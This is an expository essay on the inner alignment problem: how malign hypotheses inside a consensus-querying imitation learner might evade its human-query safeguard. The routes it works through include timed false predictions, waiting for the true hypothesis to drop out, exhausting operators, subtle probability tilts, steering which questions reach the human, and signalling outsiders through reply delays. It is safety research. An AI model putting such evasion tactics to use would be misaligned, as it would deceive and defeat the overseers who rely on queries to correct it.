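Cohen replied that spreading out is a public good among malign hypotheses. It uses up the human's time, which may help a hypothesis that makes its false prediction later, but the learner removes the ones that go first, so they gain nothing. He compared the hypotheses to firms that compete until their profits disappear, even though all would gain from higher prices. Christiano thought the comparison failed because those firms have nowhere else to sell. If there were more countries than firms, and a few attractive countries were already full of sellers, some firms would do better elsewhere.

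Both arguments treat a malign hypothesis as an agent that plans ahead, which would make sense if it simulates intelligent beings. But if the learner consults the true hypothesis and queries at every disagreement, a plainly false prediction triggers a query no matter how many other hypotheses make false predictions at the same moment. Such an agent then has no reason to avoid or seek out moments when many others make false predictions, and little reason to make one itself.

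Christiano's most general argument sets aside the hypotheses' motives. Suppose a learner that will query at most a billion times faces a billion competent malign hypotheses whose gains are the designer's losses. Christiano claimed that the designer's loss must then be at least the harm that the billionth-best opportunity for harm would cause. If the loss were smaller, the learner must have left one of the billion best opportunities without a query, and some malign hypothesis failed to exploit it. He also gave a version for learners that query at random. With two billion malign hypotheses, at least one of the two billion best opportunities has at most a one-half chance of being queried, so the expected loss is at least half the harm that the two-billionth-best opportunity would cause.

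Cohen answered that the learner decides whether to query only after the hypotheses have made their predictions, and queries if they disagree. Had any hypothesis made a false prediction in a round that passed without a query, the learner would have queried. Christiano had already noted that his argument was informal, and that he had not shown the decision to query to be independent of what any single hypothesis does. Under the consensus rule, the decision depends on what each hypothesis predicts, so Cohen's answer succeeds. Christiano's argument still works against a learner that has a fixed budget of queries and keeps acting after it has used them up.

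### Coordination and shared aims

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked why malign hypotheses could not agree to spread out. Cohen replied that they act once and cannot affect one another, so if some cooperate, any other gains just as much without contributing. The class also contains hypotheses that would exploit cooperators, so a cooperator would have to help the others indiscriminately, and he thought no sensible decision theory would recommend that.

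Hubinger pointed out that the class also contains hypotheses that cooperate unconditionally, and expected these to outlast the others. Cohen answered that a built-in tendency to cooperate takes extra code, which lowers a hypothesis's weight. He also thought hypotheses that don't cooperate would do better, just as people who pick the fruit on public trees before it ripens are the ones who get to eat it.

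A participant named Ofer suggested that malign hypotheses might cooperate because they partly share one another's aims. One of them might prefer certain control by another malign hypothesis to a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, because beings in one simulated world would probably place very little value on our world whether humans or beings from another simulation controlled it.

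His answer is less convincing for the case Ofer asked about, large neural networks that learned to imitate people and came to care about our world. Hubinger noted elsewhere in the discussion that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so their aims may be alike too. Similar networks might make their false predictions at the same time, which would reduce the number of queries. But Vlad Mikulik, another participant, warned that all the models the learner consults could then make the same error, and no disagreement would trigger a query. Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks.

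If the 100-bit gap is real, none of this strategy matters, because a program can have the date of its false prediction written into it. Specifying one of the next billion rounds takes about 30 bits. A malign program that starts 100 bits shorter than the true one can add the date and up to 70 bits of code to act on it, and still weigh at least as much as the true hypothesis. There is one such program for every round, so the learner would have to query in all billion rounds, even if the programs had no incentive to spread out and no agreement with one another.

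Cohen's clustering argument can therefore help only if the gap is small, perhaps a few dozen bits at most. Even then, it is still only an expectation about how malign hypotheses behave. Christiano thought the argument worth formalizing, because a theorem about the number of queries would depend on it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that he would just "write out in math what I said in English" and label it an assumption.

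### Waiting until the learner stops consulting the true hypothesis

Hubinger also described how malign hypotheses could avoid triggering a query. They could match the true hypothesis's predictions until they held so much of the weight that the learner no longer consulted the true hypothesis. They would then all make the same false prediction, and the learner would not query the human because it would find no disagreement.

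A malign hypothesis cannot achieve this by always giving the same probabilities as the true one, because the ratio between their weights would never change. When other hypotheses lose weight, these two gain in proportion.

A malign hypothesis that assigns different probabilities from the true one can gain weight relative to it only by luck. The chance that its relative weight ever increases a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. The limit α/w, which Cohen and colleagues proved, applies to all false hypotheses together.

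Cohen replied to Hubinger that the opportunity the malign hypotheses need never comes if α is low enough, and comes soon if α is too high. So for an imitator with a fixed α far below w, the mathematics practically rules this route out, provided the true hypothesis is in the class.

Lowering α weakens the limit on the imitator's queries. If malign hypotheses have 2^100 times the weight of the true one, w is at most 2^−100. With two actions and α set to a hundredth of w, the constant C in that limit is then at least about 10^128.

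### Exhausting the human

The other route depends on the system's operators. A billion queries over ten years is about three per second. Operators who face anything like that rate will want to raise α so that the learner considers fewer hypotheses. If they raise it too far, the true hypothesis drops out of the top set, and the malign hypotheses that remain can control the learner's actions without triggering a query.

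The proof assumes that α stays fixed, so it does not cover operators raising α partway through. If they raise α when the true hypothesis has posterior weight v, the risk from then on is at most the new α divided by v. Whether the change is safe depends on how much the earlier queries have raised v.

Suppose the true hypothesis and two billion malign ones started with equal weight, and a billion queries have removed half of the malign ones. The true hypothesis's posterior weight has doubled, so the operators can double α at no extra risk. If there were 2^100 malign hypotheses instead, removing a billion of them would raise the true hypothesis's weight by less than one part in 10^21, and doubling α would double the risk. The operators can't tell which case they are in from the number of queries, which is the same in both, or from the true hypothesis's weight, because they don't know which hypothesis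 is true.

Cohen thought that malign hypotheses would have trouble bringing this about on purpose. The first billion would have to sacrifice themselves by predicting incorrectly, for the benefit of others whose aims they do not share. They would have a selfish reason to try only if they thought α was already too high, and the record of past queries would soon show them that it was not. If none of them tries, they all go on predicting correctly and the learner works as intended.

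But queries may exhaust the human even if no malign hypothesis deliberately sacrifices itself to force them. Programs that make their false prediction at a fixed time trigger queries whether or not they benefit. The learner's ordinary ignorance also produces queries, especially early on, as do hypotheses that are crude rather than malign. A malign hypothesis that keeps predicting correctly loses nothing by waiting until the operators run out of patience for reasons it didn't cause.

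Much therefore depends on what the operators do when queries become too frequent. Cohen judged the burden by the long-run share of rounds in which the learner queries, not by the total number of queries, so he could count it as a success when a false prediction came much later and still triggered a query. Operators who can handle one query in every thousand rounds can leave α unchanged indefinitely at that rate, even if the total reaches a billion. If there are more queries than they can handle, they can have the learner stop acting whenever nobody is available to answer. Malign hypotheses can then make the system slow or useless, but a lack of answers won't lead the learner to act on a false prediction that the true hypothesis contradicts.

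## What a malign hypothesis can gain besides the queries

Besides predicting actions that the human would never take, a malign hypothesis can give slightly wrong probabilities to actions that she does take. Cohen described this possibility in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Even if every plainly false prediction would trigger a query, a malign hypothesis could still shift some probability from one of the human's usual actions to another that serves a malign purpose slightly better.

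This example is not Cohen's, but it applies the conservative imitator's rule of taking each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it. A sales representative offers a discount to half of the clients who ask for one and quotes the full price to the rest. The top set contains the true hypothesis, which gives each action a probability of 0.5, and a malign one, which gives the discount 0.1 and the full price 0.9. The imitator therefore offers the discount with probability 0.1, quotes the full price with probability 0.5, and queries her with the remaining 0.4. She splits her answers evenly, which adds 0.2 to the probability of each action. As a result, 30% of the clients who ask get the discount and 70% pay the full price.

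The tilt cannot exceed the limit used in the proof of Theorem 5. Let d be the human's own probability of some action and θ the probability of a query. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator takes the action by itself with probability at most d. Queries add θ·d, so the total is at most

d + θ·d = (1 + θ)·d.

In the example, this is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, exactly the share of clients who pay the full price. An action with d = 0 still never happens.

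Malign hypotheses that favor opposite actions also limit each other's influence. If a second one assigns probability 0.9 to the discount and 0.1 to the full price, both minimums are then 0.1 and the imitator queries 80% of the time. Each action has an overall probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if the human had made every choice.

### How long a tilt lasts

Each answer changes the malign hypothesis's weight relative to the true one. A discount multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a full price by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. On average, the logarithm of the relative weight falls with each query by

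½·ln(0.5/0.1) + ½·ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weight and α is 10^−6. The malign one leaves the top set once its relative weight has fallen by a factor of about a million (13.8 in natural log units), which takes about 27 queries. The imitator queries for 40% of clients, so the tilt lasts for about 68 clients, and about 14 of them miss out on a discount.

A smaller shift in the probabilities is harder to detect. If the malign hypothesis moves a probability of s from the discount to the full price, the imitator queries with probability s, and each query gives only about 2s² of evidence. The tilt is s/2 per client.

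| Shift (s) | Queries until it leaves the top set | Clients in that time | Discounts lost | Sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27 | 68 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 677 | 6,800 | 340 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 69,000 | 6.9 million | 35,000 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 million | 6.9 billion | 3.5 million | 6.9 |

So smaller shifts do more damage in total if the imitator runs for long enough. Over a million clients, the most damaging constant shift is about 0.019, and about 9,500 clients lose a discount. Over a hundred million clients, it is about 0.004, and about 205,000 lose one. The total loss grows as the number of clients to the power 2/3, as does the limit on the number of queries, while the share of clients affected shrinks.

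The last column of the table shows why Theorem 1, the limit on the imitator's queries, could not use squares instead of cubes. The cubes of θ add up to nearly the same number for every small shift, but the squares add up to about 690 for a shift of 0.01 and 6,900 for 0.001, and keep growing as the shift shrinks. So no limit on the squares that depends only on α, w and the number of actions could hold for all hypotheses. The constant in the theorem is much larger than this example requires, since it comes to about 10^20 while the cubes actually add up to about 7.

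The designer could remove the tilt by making the imitator always query when the top set disagrees. Removing the malign hypothesis would take no more queries, since each one supplies the same evidence, but the representative would have to handle them consecutively, with about 69,000 clients in a row for a shift of 0.01. The imitator has to tolerate some disagreement, because hypotheses can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If it tolerated a query probability of up to 0.01, the remaining tilt would be at most half a percentage point per client.

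She could also use a fixed rule to decide who gets a discount. The true hypothesis would then give one action a probability of 1 for each client. The imitator would either take that action or ask her, in which case she would take it herself, so nothing could bias the choice. But she would lose her discretion, which may be the reason for employing her.

### Precautions that the human takes rarely

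The factor 1 + θ limits how much more often an action can happen, but an action can become far rarer. Suppose the representative copies a colleague into one email in a hundred, picked at random, so that someone else might notice a deal going wrong. A malign hypothesis gives copying the colleague a probability of zero and makes every other action slightly more likely.

The imitator now never copies the colleague without querying the human first. It queries the human on 1% of emails, and she copies the colleague into 1% of those, so the colleague sees one email in 10,000. No other action has become more than 1% more likely. On average it takes 10,000 emails before one of the human's answers contradicts the malign hypothesis, and by then the colleague has missed 99 emails.

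Such omissions can add up to something the human would almost never allow. The chance that she sends 1,000 emails without copying anyone is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. For the imitator, the chance is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The factor of 1.01 per email compounds to about 21,000.

Christiano had asked Cohen about a guarantee that would exclude this by limiting how much the probability of a catastrophe could exceed the probability under the human to a small percentage that the designer chooses. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow at least in inverse proportion to that percentage. Cohen thought the approach could provide such a guarantee but had not proved it. His closest result had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on w. He was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

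The email example suggests that part of the problem is in the algorithm, since the example uses exact probabilities. Neither a lower α nor an initial training period helps if the malign hypothesis has as much weight as the true one and predicts correctly until the period ends.

A schedule would help. If the representative copies her colleague into every hundredth email, the true hypothesis gives that action a probability of 1 on those emails and the malign one gives it zero. Every minimum is then zero, so the imitator queries with certainty, and her answer removes the malign hypothesis. However, anyone who knows the schedule can keep a suspicious deal out of the hundredth email. A separate program could avoid this problem by copying the colleague at random, but it would cover only precautions that somebody thought of in advance.

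### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

Kosoy warned that steps recommended by different harmless hypotheses can form a harmful sequence, as with the three copies of a file. A malign hypothesis could exploit this if the learner lets different hypotheses decide different steps.

The imitator is safer here because its hypotheses predict each action from the whole history. After two deletions, the true hypothesis gives zero probability to deleting the last copy, so the minimum is zero. More generally, any sequence that the human would never produce contains a step that she would never take after the steps before it. The imitator can't take that step while the true hypothesis is in the top set. Sequences that she would produce only very rarely can still become much more likely, as the emails did.

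Kosoy suggested a different assumption for her own approach, that any dangerous strategy should have high Kolmogorov complexity relative to the human. This means that a program describing the strategy would have to be long even if it could use a complete model of the human's behaviour. The assumption seems doubtful for the file-clearing program, because "delete every copy" is a very short strategy. Kosoy offered the assumption only as a rough direction.

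The person who answers also needs to see the history. If the program asks the scientist about deleting three identical files, several weeks apart, without mentioning the earlier deletions, she may say yes each time. She would then have approved destroying the data, and a learner that predicts her answers perfectly would destroy it too. Showing her the earlier deletions prevents this, but makes every question take longer to answer.

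### When asking is itself harmful

Kosoy's safety argument also assumed that a safe behaviour stays safe if the learner queries instead of acting. She said this assumption should be questioned but set the issue aside. The proofs about the imitator avoid the problem because the human's choice arrives in the same round as the query. In reality, pressure in a tank may keep rising while the learner waits to hear whether to open a valve.

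A malign hypothesis can cause such a delay. If the human would certainly open the valve, the hypothesis only has to predict that she would leave it shut. The learner then queries her, and her answer removes the hypothesis, but the delay has already happened. A malign hypothesis otherwise has little reason to make a false prediction that would trigger a query, but it has one if the delay serves its purpose. A thousand malign hypotheses could each delay a different critical decision.

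Christiano wanted machines to act without waiting for human answers. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a page from his blog on AI control, considers systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. A person may need minutes or hours to make a decision that a machine makes in seconds. In his scheme, the machine always acts on its prediction of what the human would say. It consults her about a random sample of decisions, perhaps 0.001%, and she can answer long after the machine has acted. Because there is no hurry, she can think for longer, and a committee or even an electorate could take her place.

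This removes the delay but gives up the protection against a single false prediction. If 0.001% of decisions are reviewed, there is a 99.999% chance that nobody reviews the one on which a malign hypothesis predicts falsely, and a review may come too late anyway. Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether a machine or a hurried human better predicts what a person would decide after long deliberation. The experiment would be useful for ordinary errors, but it would not reveal a hypothesis that predicts correctly until after the experiment.

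A safe action to take while waiting would solve the problem. For example, a relief valve can open by itself when the pressure gets too high. But engineers have to design such an action for each kind of emergency, and for some decisions no safe action exists. In those cases, the operators need someone who can answer within the time the emergency allows, at any hour.

#### Many systems waiting at once

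Christiano also asked whether all the aligned systems might stop at the same time. Suppose a company runs 10,000 machines, each of which queries in one round out of every thousand. If the queries are spread evenly, ten arrive per round. If all the machines query in the same round and then not for another 999, the average is unchanged, but 10,000 questions arrive at once. Ten operators taking two minutes per question would need more than 33 hours to answer them. A bound on the share of rounds in which each machine queries allows both cases.

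Machines with the same hypotheses will tend to stop at the same time when something happens that is new to all of them. If a malign hypothesis makes its false prediction on a fixed date, every machine that consults it will query on that date. Machines without this safeguard would keep acting while the others are stopped.

If the machines share their answers, one reply can remove the malign hypothesis from all of them. Christiano expected such systems to share training data to reduce the cost of supervision. But if the machines stop because many hypotheses disagree about a new situation, one answer may leave much of that disagreement unresolved. The designer could give the machines different priors so that they stop at different times, but they would need more answers in total.

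In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy replied that people should start with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, rather than with trillions of supervised robots, and leave this problem to that project. This avoids simultaneous stopping at first, but it postpones most of what people would want such machines for. The single project might also still have to wait for an answer at a bad moment.

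### Which questions reach the human

If a learner waits for its inputs instead of generating them, a malign hypothesis cannot invent a question to manipulate the human. But the learner still asks her about the inputs on which its hypotheses disagree, so a malign hypothesis can influence which questions she sees by disagreeing with the other hypotheses.

Small shifts suit this well. In the discount example, a malign hypothesis with a shift of 0.1 causes about 677 queries before it leaves the top set. It could make that shift only for clients from one industry and predict correctly for everyone else. Almost all the questions the representative receives would then concern that industry. She might conclude that it was the main source of difficult cases, or neglect other industries. None of the questions would be strange, and each would be about a real client.

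Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes how to keep a learner from influencing what a human reviews. The system randomly chooses which cases she will label after the learner has acted on them. If the learner can't predict the random draw, the cases she labels can't differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano had ordinary supervised learning in mind, where the danger is that training examples may not resemble later ones. He thought cruder methods would usually be enough in practice.

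A learner that queries on disagreement could supplement its queries with random reviews, but not replace them. If the representative reviews as many random clients as disputed ones, she can see that one industry accounts for 5% of the random clients and 90% of the disputed ones. This doubles her work and doesn't prevent the imbalance. She can correct for it in her own view of the business, but the imitator will still have learned mostly about the clients that the malign hypothesis singled out.

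Asking more questions also raises the chance that at least one answer is wrong. When the learner treats each answer as certain, a single error can remove the true hypothesis. If a tired scientist is wrong once in a thousand answers, the chance of at least one error in a thousand answers is 63%. Under Kosoy's rule, a malign hypothesis could therefore benefit from queries that remove other malign hypotheses, even if the operators never run out of patience. Having two people answer independently would reduce the chance that both make the same error on some question to about 0.1%, but it would double the number of answers needed. People who work from the same misleading summary are not independent, however.

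Too few questions might also be harmful. Arbital notes that if a machine consults its overseer once a century, she may have forgotten what she is supposed to do. Christiano thought this easy to avoid, because one person can oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions each day. He didn't measure how the quality of answers depends on how many a person gives, which a designer would need to know to decide how many queries a particular person can safely handle.

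### When it matters who acts

Kosoy raised another difficulty, which is that a human taking an action and a machine taking the same action are physically different events. An engineer who opens a valve by hand may hear it grinding, while a program that sends the signal to open it receives no sound. A malign hypothesis might exploit such differences.

Cohen and colleagues rule them out in Theorems 4 and 5 by assuming that the setting is fair, meaning that neither the environment's responses nor the human's choices depend on who chose each action. They doubt that imitation would achieve anything without this condition, because the same actions could have different consequences.

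Both halves of the condition are easy to violate. If the imitator replies to clients within seconds and the human takes two hours, a client can tell from the delay who wrote each email. The condition also fails if the human's answers get worse as she receives more queries, because her choices then depend on how often the imitator has queried her.

Visible delays might even let a malign hypothesis send messages to someone outside the company who knows what to look for. Over 22 emails, a shift of 0.1 has about a 90% chance of causing at least one slow reply, and without a shift there are none. Each such signal takes about two queries on average, so the hypothesis could send about 300 of them before it leaves the top set. Holding every reply for two hours would hide the difference, but the company would lose the speed it probably bought the system for.

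A hypothesis might also affect the world without changing any prediction. The learner has to run its hypotheses to compare them, and running a program uses power, produces heat and changes the state of a machine. Kosoy warned that the consensus approach does nothing against malign hypotheses that attack through these side effects, and Cohen agreed that this was worth noting. The best remedy Kosoy knew was homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A program run this way has far less control over the physical patterns it produces, because they depend on a key it doesn't have. But computing on encrypted data takes much more computation, and the learner would have to do it for every hypothesis it consults.
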